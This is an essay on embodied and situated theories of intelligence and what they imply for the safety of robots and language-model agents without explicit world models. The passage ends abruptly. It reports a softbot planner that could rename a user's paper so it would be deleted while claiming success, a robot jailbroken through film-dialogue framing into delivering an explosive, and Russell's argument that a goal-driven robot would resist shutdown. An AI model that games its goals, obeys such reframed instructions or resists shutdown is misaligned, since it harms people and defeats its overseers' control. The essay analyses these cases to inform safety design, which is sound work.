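# Embodied and situated theories of intelligence and the safety of AI systems without an explicit world model

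## What the embodied and situated critique claimed, and which systems are in question

Embodied and situated theories of intelligence hold that competent behaviour comes largely from an agent's continual contact with its surroundings, and depends much less on reasoning over an internal description of the world than earlier researchers supposed. The theories took shape in the 1980s among people who built mobile robots and game-playing programs and were unhappy with the artificial intelligence of the day. At the same time, some philosophers and cognitive scientists were reaching similar conclusions about people and animals.

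The critique bears on AI safety because people usually picture a dangerous machine as one that has a goal, predicts the results of different courses of action, and takes the one that best serves the goal. An overseer can at least hope to find and inspect that machine's goal and predictions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and his allies built working machines that had no such parts. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots and software agents, also lack any part that an engineer built to model the world, as do many of the networks that now control robots. Whether they have acquired something similar through training is still disputed. How far the critique applies to them depends on exactly what it claimed, which was rather less than its slogans suggest.

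### The design under attack

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, the best known of the early mobile robots, around 1970. Shakey's camera took a picture of a room, and an off-board computer analysed the picture and merged the result into a set of logical statements about where things were. A planning program called STRIPS used those statements to find a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, and other programs broke the sequence down into movements. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, called this pattern the sense-model-plan-act framework. He objected that, once the model existed, the planner could operate in it without reference to the actual world.

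The arrangement worked, but only in rooms its builders had prepared. These were bare apart from large blocks and wedges, whose faces were painted different colours to make the edges clear, and dark baseboards marked where the evenly lit walls met the floor. Even so, the robots were painfully slow. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, also from 1991, Brooks put one pass through the cycle at one to five minutes or more, with most of the computing time spent on perception and building the model and relatively little on planning. The robots also handled change poorly. Shakey's experimenters sometimes had a "gremlin" secretly move a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours, and the robot could discover the change only later, if it mattered to the task. The Cart, a similar robot at Stanford, failed when the sun moved, because the shifting shadows threw off its estimate of its own position.

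Researchers had assumed that they could solve the static case first and then extend the solution to a changing world. According to Brooks, nobody ever extended any of these early systems this way. From about 1984, several groups independently concluded that the framework itself was at fault, and that a complete internal model of the surroundings was impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action.

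### One robot, layer by layer

Brooks first described his alternative, the subsumption architecture, in 1986. It replaces the chain from perception through modelling and planning to action with a stack of layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour by itself. The designer gets the lowest layer working on a real robot, leaves it in place, and adds another on top. Each layer consists of small finite state machines, devices with a handful of internal states that change when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The messages between them are just small numbers.

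A newer layer can inhibit a connection in an older one, which blocks the messages on it, or suppress the connection, which replaces the messages with the newer layer's own. Either effect ends after two ticks of the robot's clock, about 0.08 seconds on most of Brooks's machines, unless the newer layer keeps sending messages. The older layer therefore regains control almost immediately when the newer one stops.

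*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes how this worked in Allen, Brooks's first robot, which had sonar range sensors and could measure its own travel from its wheels (odometry). The lowest layer avoided obstacles. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from its source, with a strength inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The total push was proportional to −Σ **u**ᵢ/dᵢ², where **u**ᵢ is the direction of echo *i* and dᵢ is its distance, so an object at half a metre pushed sixteen times as hard as one at two metres. When the total passed a threshold, the robot moved in the direction of the push. A separate reflex halted it if it was moving forward and something was directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then move away without hitting anything.

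The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds, it generated a random heading, added the push from obstacles as a vector, and sent the sum down to replace the first layer's output. The halt reflex kept working as before. The third layer made Allen explore by using sonar to look for distant places and replacing the random heading with one towards such a place. The push from obstacles was added to this heading too, so the robot often didn't go where the third layer directed it. The third layer could detect this only through odometry, and it then sent down a correction.

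Suppose Allen is heading for the far end of a room and someone steps into its way. Echoes from that side return sooner, the push grows, and the sum of the two vectors bends the robot's path. If the person is directly ahead, the reflex stops the robot. Once the person has passed, the odometry shows that Allen is off its heading, and the third layer corrects the course. Allen had no internal representation of a person, had no map of the room and did not choose between routes, although an onlooker would naturally say that it noticed somebody, planned a way round and resumed its journey. Its behaviour was not purely reflexive, however, because its top layer chose a destination and tracked progress towards it. Brooks himself called that layer non-reactive.

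Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, was built to find soda cans, pick them up and bring them back to where it had started. Its programmers allowed it to store nothing for more than three seconds and allowed no internal messages between the modules that generated its behaviours. After the laser scanner had lined the robot up with a can, the arm's modules detected that the wheels had stopped turning and moved the arm, with no signal from the scanner. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could give Herbert a can and it would carry on from there. Herbert found its way home by rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", with one set for an empty hand and another for a full one. Brooks reported more than a hundred successful pick-ups and many hours of reliable navigation, but only one demonstration of the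 whole errand.

Observers credited Herbert with planning paths and building maps, but it did neither. He concluded that it is very easy to attribute more internal structure to a system than it has.

### What Brooks conceded

Brooks accepted partial models of the world, provided that each layer extracted only the aspects that mattered to it. He rejected explicit representations of goals and the traditional schemes in which a central store of symbols matched objects one to one. Many readers took the movement's slogan, "The world is its own best model", to mean that a robot should contain no model of anything, a criticism Brooks called invalid. His student Maja Matarić built Toto, a robot that mapped landmarks as it wandered round an office and then used the map to navigate. Each landmark had its own small network of state machines, which compared the landmark detector's output with predictions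 from neighbouring nodes, and no central program read or maintained the whole map. It is hard to call this anything but a model of the world, though a limited and scattered one.

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, proposed to build complete creatures out of parallel "activity producers" that interact directly with the world and very little with each other. In his other paper of that year, he denied secretly thinking that a hybrid with conventional reasoning would be necessary. He believed the new approach could cover the whole of human intelligence, but said this was an empirical question. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh doubted it. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) granted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but held that there is a limit to how far a creature without concepts can go. The philosopher Andy Clark, quoted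 in Jordanous (2020), *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, put the limit at "representation-hungry" tasks, which concern things that are distant, abstract or non-existent. Deciding what to do about a contract that someone may sign next year is such a task, but avoiding a chair is not.

The robots showed that certain behaviours that seem to require a world model and a plan can arise without them. A different system that behaves similarly may still have them. Brooks was careful about this, writing that the most either side could hope to show for a while was that some approach is sufficient to produce interesting intelligence.

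### Acting without a plan

Brooks based his case on robots that mostly moved about. Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, studied an activity that looks much more like planning. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presents a program that played the commercial video game Pengo. In the game, a penguin fights bees by kicking ice cubes at them, and the cubes slide in straight lines until they hit something. The program showed what Agre and Chapman called "apparently planful activity" with no explicit model of its world.

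*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) describes a position in which no cube lines up with the bee. One cube would line up if the penguin kicked it to the right and it stopped against a second cube. A planning program would construct four steps: walk to the left of the first cube, kick it, walk round to the top of it, and kick it again. It would also have to keep checking for many things that could spoil the plan, such as the bee wandering off or another bee disturbing the cubes. Pengi constructed no plan. Its visual system picked out spatial arrangements, and its wiring tied each arrangement to a move. If a cube next to the penguin lined up with a bee and nothing stood between them, Pengi kicked the cube. If such a cube was nearby but not next to the penguin, Pengi moved the penguin towards it. If neither held but the two-cube arrangement was on the screen, Pengi went to the first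 cube to kick it against the second.

Both programs might well make the same four moves. The planner makes the fourth because it is the next step in its plan, whereas Pengi makes it because a kick from the penguin's current position will probably kill the bee, whatever its earlier moves were. If the bee wanders off halfway through, the plan no longer works, but Pengi responds to whatever is now on the screen. Pengi needed very little machinery to do this because it kept no record of individual bees. It used representations such as "the bee I am chasing", which could refer to different bees at different times. Agre and Chapman called such representations deictic, after words like "this" and "here", whose reference depends on the situation.

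Pengi did anticipate in a way, because its wiring contained the fact that a cube with a clear path to the bee will reach it. Agre and Chapman complained about a reader who took them to deny all looking ahead. They claimed that each moment's action came from a fresh assessment of that moment. They also acknowledged that the program was only partly wired and regularly did silly things in situations they had not yet provided for. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman later summarized the general position that plans and planning are neither necessary for activity nor necessarily useful in it.

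The two men still saw a use for plans. They distinguished two views of what a plan is. In one, a plan is a program that the agent executes step by step. In the other, it is a piece of communication, more like directions from a friend, which the agent uses as one resource among several in deciding what to do. In their videotapes of people playing cooperative arcade games, one player would shout "Turn left!", the other would first turn right to shoot a monster behind a door, and both would regard the instruction as carried out. They suggested that a harder version of Pengo might require Pengi to consult a plan, which might well consist of natural language. This passing remark from 1988 comes close to describing what language-model agents now do.

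### Skill, rules and neural networks

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had been making a related argument about people since the 1960s. He argued that beginners at driving or chess follow rules, while experts respond to the situation as a whole, as long experience has taught them. If that is right, a researcher who asks experts for their rules and programs them into a computer is collecting rules that the experts no longer use. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart wrote in 1988 that the symbolic approach was failing because it assumed that "there must be a theory of every domain", a line that Jordanous quotes as part of the background to Brooks's work.

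In the same essay, the Dreyfus brothers welcomed neural networks, with one reservation. A network that learns from examples can come to respond appropriately without anyone writing down a theory of the task, which is how they thought human skill worked. But they thought a network would generalise as people do only if it shared a good deal of the human situation, including something like a human body and its needs. Brooks, by contrast, called his approach completely unrelated to neural networks in a footnote to his 1990 paper. So the critique has two lines of descent, and only the one from Dreyfus leads directly to systems that learn. This matters for safety because the designers of Allen and Herbert wired in every layer and could say what each connection was for, which nobody can do for a network with billions of learned weights.

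Enactivism, which took its name from a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, makes the most radical claim of the family. On this view, cognition is something an organism does in dealing with its surroundings, and the mind has no inner picture of an independent world to consult. Some enactivists also argue that only a living body that maintains itself can be an agent in the full sense. In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) draw on this tradition and on phenomenology, the philosophical description of lived experience, to dispute the usual way of describing neural networks. They argue that when engineers extract a network's internal activations and call them a representation of an image, the activations are a representation for the engineers, who chose to use them that way. This argument counts against the idea that networks contain symbols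 that map one to one onto things. It has less force against the weaker idea, testable by experiment, that some internal state varies with a feature of the world and the network uses that state.

### Situated, embodied, both or neither

In 1991 Brooks distinguished the critique's two key terms, "situated" and "embodied", which people now often conflate. A situated system deals with the here and now of its surroundings, which directly influence its behaviour, rather than with abstract descriptions. An embodied system has a body, and its actions immediately affect what it senses. Brooks's example of a system that is situated but not embodied was an airline reservation system, which answers thousands of requests a second and varies its responses as its database changes, but interacts with the world only through messages. His example of one that is embodied but not situated was an industrial spray-painting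 robot, which corrects for gravity as it moves but runs through a fixed series of actions without perceiving the shape of the object in front of it.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, repeated the definitions and gave an example of each of the four combinations. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither situated nor embodied. A robot that is thrown into the air and moves its limbs to cancel its spin before a net catches it is embodied but not situated. A robot with a movable face that holds an appropriate conversation is situated "but not really embodied", because it has no physical interaction with its environment. His example of both is his company's warehouse robot, which avoids people, goes where the management system sends it, and yields to a light push on its handle no matter how heavy its load is.

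By these definitions, a system can meet half of the critique's requirements without a body, and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington had already argued from this point. In *Intelligence without Robots* (Etzioni, 1993), he accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but replied that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for the purpose. Operating systems and databases are also real environments, and they are much cheaper to work with than physical ones.

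His group built agents to go with the argument and called them softbots, short for software robots. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994), in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, explain that a softbot acts through commands that change things, such as moving a file, and senses through commands that report on things, such as listing a directory. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, added electronic mail, file transfer and early search services. Much of what Brooks had said about offices turned out to hold for computers. No agent can have a complete model of such an environment, because no agent has the names of all the files on all the machines it can reach. The information it does have goes out of date as users log in and out and rename or delete things, so it has to keep checking.

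The softbot dealt with this using a planner, a goal manager and a central store of beliefs, quite contrary to Brooks's approach. Its designers found that a planner free to satisfy its goals by any means could do damage. If the softbot had to find out which file was named "core-dump" in order to delete it, the planner could rename somebody's paper "core-dump" and report success, and the paper would then be deleted. Etzioni and colleagues therefore introduced a separate type of goal for finding something out without changing it, and another, "hands-off", that forbids the plan to alter a given fact. They could add these constraints because the softbot's goals and plans were explicit objects with a defined format.

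Etzioni's reply thus separates two features of Brooks's robots, being situated and lacking a world model. An agent can be situated in software with or without a world model. Today's language-model agents work in the same kind of environment as the softbot and even use the same shell commands, but nobody built them a belief store or a planner.

### What counts as a world model

The term "world model" has no agreed meaning. Brooks complained in January that those who talk about world models all understand them differently, each in a way that suits the speaker. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that researchers apply the term to learned simulators, video generators, and models that predict future observations and actions together, and adds that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. Zhu defines the term broadly,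 as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. For questions of safety, it is more useful to define a world model narrowly, as something that predicts how the environment will change, particularly in response to an action.

A world model in the narrow sense predicts what would happen if the agent took a given action. In Zhu's notation, it gives the probability of the next state from the current state and an action, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, e), where *e* is the environment. A policy determines what the agent does now. It gives the probability of each action from the history of observations and actions so far and the task, π(aₜ | hₜ, g). Planning means choosing an action by comparing the predicted consequences of several courses of action, so it needs a source of predictions. A model-free system learned to act directly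 from observations and has no world model component to plan with.

A world model is explicit when it is a separate component that the system or its designers can consult, like Shakey's logical description of its rooms together with the rules for what each action would change. It is implicit when training has left predictive knowledge in a system's weights or behaviour although nobody built a component for it. It is absent when a system has neither such a component nor such knowledge, as in Allen's lowest layer. A system's design shows whether it has an explicit model, but finding out whether it has an implicit one takes experiments, and it is hard to establish that it has none.

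A language model takes in text and produces probabilities for the next word fragment. It has no component that models the world, and when it only continues a document, it is hardly more situated than the program for common divisors. But its training text can include records of action, such as a log of someone's terminal session with alternating commands and machine responses. A model trained on this log learns a policy by predicting the commands and learns the consequences of actions by predicting the responses. Zhu makes the general point that the same training objective can teach both, depending on the preceding text and what the model must predict from it.

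A language-model agent is the same network inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. The network issues a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text that the network reads, and the next command depends on that result. By Brooks's definition, this is situated action without a body, as in his example of an airline reservation system, though the agent, unlike that system, can delete the database. Brooks does not dispute that such systems act, and he now expects that people will have to surround language models with mechanisms that restrict what they can do.

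A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. Such models commonly learn from recorded demonstrations and have no separate world model, but some recent designs, which Zhu calls world-action models, learn to predict future observations together with actions. Although vision-language-action models have a body in the obvious sense, Brooks doubts that they are embodied in the sense he means. In the sentence he marked as the most important in his January essay, he argued that current training produces "just apps with legs and arms" because it ignores the forces and inertias of a physical robot or tries to cancel them out.

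Unlike Allen, Herbert and Pengi, a language model can write out a plan. When asked to reorganise a company's files, it may list the steps, or it may describe two ways of doing the job, predict what would go wrong with each, and pick one. A bare list of steps is not planning in the sense above, but the comparison is if it determines what the system does next. The planning then happens in the text, even though nobody built the network with a world model component. Sometimes the text will be closer to what Agre and Chapman described, a resource that the agent draws on and departs from. A reader cannot tell from the wording alone which of the two it is, and a system may also act competently without writing a plan.

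Anyone responsible for systems like Brooks's robots faces two questions. The first is how much a system can do, for good or harm, without an explicit plan. The second is what people must be able to inspect, test and limit when there may be no plan to read.

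## The view that safety must come from limits around the system

Brooks thinks the limits matter most, and that people should put them outside the learned system: "More training doesn't make things better necessarily. Boxing things in does." He expects people to put mechanisms around language models to keep them "boxed in". In his predictions for the decade to 2036, he wrote that nobody had yet invented these mechanisms for most applications, and that the arms races would be over them.

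His reason is that a model trained to predict the next word produces something that sounds like an answer whether or not it is one. For example, when he was moving a compiler to Apple's M1 chips, ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions that used library calls with plausible names. The linker, which connects compiled code to its libraries, then reported that no such calls existed. It caught the error without any access to ChatGPT's workings, which is roughly what Brooks wants a box to do. Besides boxes, he expects models that can explain which data led to which outputs to be key to safe use.

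How much a model learns about the world from predicting text remains an open question. Whatever the answer, overseers have reason to limit what a system can do if it is usually right but nobody can inspect why.

### Size, energy and falling

Brooks is just as wary of learned control in walking robots. He predicts that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe for people to be near unless someone invents new kinds of mechanism. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) explains the physics behind this prediction.

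People have springy legs, with tendons that store energy in one step and return it in the next. Today's humanoid robots have stiff legs and powerful motors that add energy whenever the robot begins to tip. If the robot recovers, its legs remove the extra energy by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, the energy stays in its legs, which swing freely and hit anyone in the way at high speed. Brooks thinks companies have added reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to an older balancing algorithm. The robots fall less often as a result, but the falls are still dangerous.

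Brooks warns the many people who have felt safe standing next to a half-size humanoid not to assume that a larger one would be as safe. If every length grows by a factor *s*, mass grows by s³, and he assumes that energy grows in the same proportion. A robot 1.5 times as tall would then have 1.5³ = 3.375 times the energy, and one twice as tall would have 2³ = 8 times.

The arithmetic is right, and the result holds if both robots' limbs move at the same speed, because kinetic energy is ½mv². But he derives it from F = ma at equal acceleration, which gives force rather than energy. Energy is force times distance, and the distances also grow, so under his assumption the energy grows as s⁴, or about 5 and 16 times. The energy released by the fall, mgh, also grows as s⁴, so his figures are too low, if anything. In January he restated the argument as danger growing with the cube of the robot's weight,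 but he must have meant the cube of its height.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives the average humanoid now on offer as 163 cm tall and 66 kg. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 m, the fall releases 66 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 520 joules, not counting any energy the motors have added. An exact half-size copy would weigh about 8 kg and release 32 joules. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, and has kept his own distance since Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, fell over when he was standing too close to it. Many manufacturers are introducing lighter robots, but these can't hold up an elderly person, which is one of the main jobs people want humanoids for.

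### A layer that works whatever the policy does

Keeping three metres away is a crude form of a more general design called a safety filter, a simple protective layer that engineers can put between the learned policy and the motors. The filter checks each action the policy proposes, lets the safe ones through and blocks or replaces the rest. Allen's reflex to stop in front of an obstacle did much the same for the layers above it.

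Take a wheeled robot driving towards a wall at speed *v*. When the filter orders a stop, a delay τ passes before the brakes act, and they then slow the robot at a constant rate *a*. The distance it needs is

d = vτ + v²/(2a).

At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 1 m/s², the robot rolls 0.4 m before the brakes act and another 2 m while they do, which makes 2.4 m. At 1 m/s it needs only 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m. Solving the formula for speed gives the filter its rule:

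v_max = √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ,

where *d* is now the free distance ahead. With 2.4 m free, the robot may do 2 m/s. With 1 m free, it may do about 1.2 m/s, and if the policy asks for 1.8, the filter sends 1.2 to the motors.

The rule works because it always leaves the robot room to stop. If the robot can stop in the space it has now and it brakes, its stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as that space does, so it can still stop at every later moment. The filter can let the policy take any action that leaves the robot able to stop. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its speed, so it still holds if engineers retrain or replace the policy.

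The filter still needs a small, correct model of braking. Suppose a wet floor halves the robot's braking to 0.5 m/s². The robot now needs 4.4 m to stop from 2 m/s, and a filter that still allows only 2.4 m will let it hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s. The calculation also assumes that the obstacle does not move. Stopping from 2 m/s on a dry floor takes 2.2 s, and in that time a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 3.3 m, so the filter would have to order the stop at 5.7 m. The braking formula predicts how the robot's situation will change after an action, so it is an explicit world model, though a tiny one, and an engineer can check it.

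Control engineers extend the idea to arms and legs with control barrier functions. They define a quantity *h* that is positive as long as the system is safe. In this example, *h* is the free distance minus the stopping distance. The filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action needed to keep *h* from falling below zero. *VLSA* (2025) proposes a plug-in constraint layer of this general kind for vision-language-action models.

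### Robots that finish the job unsafely

Tests suggest that vision-language-action models need limits around them. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) added safety measurements to two existing collections of simulated tasks and ran 24 vision-language-action policies on them. The policies ranked differently on safety than on how often they completed tasks, so the usual success scores are a poor guide to safety. In a small trial, a real robot arm also completed some tasks unsafely.

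The same work bears on Brooks's remark about training. Further training on the benchmark's own safety labels raised one policy's safety rate on one group of tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%. That cut unsafe behaviour by nearly two fifths, to 9.2%. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) generated 19,700 collision-free demonstrations and evaluated eight models trained on them. More varied data helped, but it did not close the safety gap. Brooks's word "necessarily" matters because training does make these robots safer, though so far not safe enough to do without other protection.

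Filters have done fairly well in comparable tests. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested one on simulated agents that follow spoken-style directions through a building. The filter blocked forward steps that it predicted would end in a collision, moved the agent clear, and returned control to the unchanged policy. This removed most of the steps with collisions for several types of agent. Where the simulator did not let agents slide along obstacles, the filter also helped them reach their goals more often.

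The guarantee in the braking example is harder to get for a robot arm on a cluttered table. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds barrier constraints into the process that generates the robot's movements. It reports 82.81% collision avoidance and 81.62% task success, better than both the unprotected model and a filter that corrects one action at a time, but the robot still collided in about one run in six. A correct barrier calculation can still fail to prevent a collision if the robot's estimate of the obstacle's position is wrong.

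In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang and Xu (2026) tested whether three general-purpose vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text, could recognise contact and warn of it in advance. The best result on either task was 56% on a score that balances missed dangers against false alarms, where a perfect monitor would get 100%. A monitor this unreliable should not control an emergency brake. A range sensor used with the braking formula can do less, but an engineer can specify the conditions in which it will work.

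A limit on distance is also the wrong safeguard once a robot has to handle objects. *SafeStage* (2026) points out that manipulation requires deliberate contact, and that many hazards come from physical relations specific to the task, which a count of collisions will miss. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The arm might make the same movement in both cases and stay well within any limit on speed or force.

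### When stopping is the hazard

The braking filter works only if a stopped robot is safe. Safety standards require industrial robots to have an emergency stop button that cuts power to their motors. But if someone presses such a button on a humanoid that is actively balancing, the robot may fall on them.

Brooks dealt with a milder version of this problem at his former company, Rethink Robotics, which made a two-armed factory robot called Baxter. Baxter had no legs, but an arm could drop on a person's hand when the power went off. The company developed a circuit that used the current generated by the unpowered motors to brake the arms strongly, so they fell slowly. The circuit was a good protective layer because it needed no power of its own. Brooks thinks something similar may be possible for falling humanoids, but it has not been invented yet.

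Agility's Digit robot instead crouches when it detects a possible safety problem and curls up on the floor when it powers off, according to FutureParty, a newsletter relaying a report in The Information. This seems sensible, but crouching requires working motors, sensors and software, and an emergency stop is supposed to work when those have failed.

Prather and Keller's study group found the same difficulty throughout the existing standards. Recovering balance requires sensing, internal modelling, motion planning and control, so the protective function is about as complicated as the behaviour it protects people from. Safety equipment is usually rated by its dangerous failures per hour. That suits a relay that may burn out, but a humanoid can fall even when every part works, because of how it is standing or what it is standing on. The group found no test methods for validating balance as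 a safety function, and concluded that designers of actively balanced robots can reduce but not eliminate the hazard of falling.

Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told a trade conference that humanoid makers lacked even a basic emergency stop, Tech Briefs reported. ISO, the international standards body, has a committee draft of safety requirements for self-balancing robots, but it covers only industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For now the dependable limit is a fence, which protects people whatever the robot's policy does but also prevents the robot from doing work that requires contact, such as helping someone out of bed.

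### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis in the city to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car might also request a "confirmation check" before crossing. Brooks takes this to mean that a person looks at the car's camera images and tells it what to do. This is the sort of limit he recommends, because it does not leave an unusual scene to the car's software alone. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than people could answer them, leaving cars waiting in the road.

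In March 2026, city supervisors questioned Waymo about its robotaxis stalling during the December power outage. The Voice of San Francisco reported that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area and that Waymo had recorded 1,593 stoppages there, each lasting at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all 800 cars had asked for help at once and each check had taken a minute, the last car would have waited about twelve minutes, even with every assistant working on San Francisco.

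SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The city's emergency department called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, and it weakens the case for relying on simple limits. Asking for help when unsure is a reasonable rule for one car, but all the cars relied on the same small group of people, and the power cut made them all ask at once. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this problem. Bryant Walker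 Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, noted on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. He also doubted that a car waiting for help in a traffic lane is in a safe state.

Waymo responded by relaxing the limit. It can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, and its product director told the supervisors that cars at traffic lights that are out then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Brooks describes this as solving the problem by removing a safety feature. He has a point, although by that evening the feature had itself become a hazard. Whether the streets are safer without it depends on how well the driving software handles these junctions unaided, and the outside check was supposed to reduce reliance on that software.

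Brooks also wonders what will happen in the next big earthquake, when the mobile network may be down and the human helpers may have their own families to look after. Officials have sought blunter limits. ABC7's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, and that the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered the company off its freeways in November after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Such a ban requires neither remote assistants nor a theory of the software, but it stops safe freeway trips as well as dangerous ones.

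### What to guard in a language agent

One number captures most of the danger from a wheeled robot, but no comparable number exists for a language-model agent. The agent's harness can still enforce some useful limits that are as firm as the braking rule, such as allowing the agent to write only to one folder, spend no more than a hundred dollars a day, or reach only certain websites. These limits hold whatever the network produces, provided that the harness enforces them correctly and the agent cannot change the harness.

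However, any set of permissions that leaves an agent useful also allows much of the harm it can do. Suppose a company lets an agent email its customers. The same command can send a correct invoice or a false accusation of fraud, and only the meaning of the message differs. A filter that counts messages would miss the accusation, and holding messages for a person to approve would recreate Waymo's queue once there were enough agents. Judging the content automatically requires understanding it, which in practice means using another language model, whose judgement is no easier to inspect.

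The effects of a language agent's actions are also harder to predict. Etzioni's softbot could obey a "hands-off" constraint because its designers had described in advance what each command would change. A language agent can write and run a new program, and no short formula gives the result. Halting is not always safe either, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the records in neither place. Engineers can restore some margin for stopping safely by making actions reversible, keeping backups, or giving the agent a trial copy of the system that it can break, but a sent email cannot be taken back.

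Some roboticists have given up on relying on external limits alone. The GRASP Lab article describes an experiment in which someone got a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's guardrails, by presenting the instructions as film dialogue. Pappas and his colleagues recommend checks at several stages of the system, which Brooks could accept. But they also want to improve the model's own judgement through explicit rules in its instructions and training data that teaches it when an action is unsafe. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical support for this approach by proving that filters outside a language model cannot be complete. Brooks never promised that external limits would be complete. He forecast arms races, which would require developers to keep rebuilding those limits.

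## The view that systems without a living body are not the agents that risk arguments assume

Brooks wants limits around learned systems because they can go wrong without anyone being able to inspect why. Other people in the embodied tradition give a reason to worry less, at least about an AI system that escapes human control. They hold that something without a living body is not an agent in the full sense, and the best-known arguments for catastrophe seem to need an agent. Set out in steps, the case is:

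1. Arguments for catastrophic risk assume an agent that has aims of its own and is competent at most kinds of task.
2. Only a system that has to keep itself alive, or does something very like it, has aims of its own.
3. Competence at most kinds of task requires common sense, which comes from living in a body.
4. Today's learned models neither keep themselves alive nor live in a body.
5. The arguments therefore do not apply to today's learned models.

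The premises come from different writers, some of whom would reject the conclusion. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny that language models are autonomous agents, but they also object to the view that the risks will fade once everyone sees that the models are only statistics.

### Aims that come from staying alive

The premise about aims comes from the enactivists. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for being an agent. An agent must produce and maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings (individuality). What it needs to continue existing must set a standard by which things go well or badly for it (normativity). It must also be the source of its interactions with the environment and adjust them to meet that standard (interactional asymmetry).

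Proponents of this view often use the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism maintains its membrane and the chemical reactions inside, and those reactions need sugar to continue. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium, and a poison that dissolves the membrane is bad for it, whether or not anyone is there to judge. When the bacterium swims towards a higher concentration of sugar, it is acting on a standard that comes from its own metabolism. People have this kind of standard too, but they also have habits and identities that they maintain by acting on them. A philosopher, for example, maintains her identity as a philosopher by struggling to get a paper right.

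According to Barandiaran and Almendros, ChatGPT fails the test. Engineers make it and keep it running. It is unclear whether to test the text, the network or the hardware, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is computing. The system is not at constant risk of falling apart, so it has no needs that could give rise to a standard of its own. People supplied the standard, which is the error measure used in training. Whether the system meets the condition of interactional asymmetry is less clear. A bare network only responds to a prompt, but it starts more of the activity when a harness gives it memory, tools and a way to write instructions to itself. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some control of his life by leaving himself notes and photographs.

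The enactive account plausibly explains why anything matters to a bacterium, but it is less useful as a premise about risk. Enactivists start with a system that must maintain itself and derive its aims from that need, whereas the usual risk arguments start with a system that already has an aim and derive self-preservation from it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee while it is off. It need not value its existence for any other reason. If Russell's reasoning is sound, a system could meet none of the enactivist criteria for agency and still resist being shut down.

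A single test for agency may also be too crude, because a system can have less agency than a bacterium in one respect and still do things that no bacterium could. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) distinguishes several kinds and levels of agency and considers the distinctive risks from AI systems that have some of them.

### Who sets the standard

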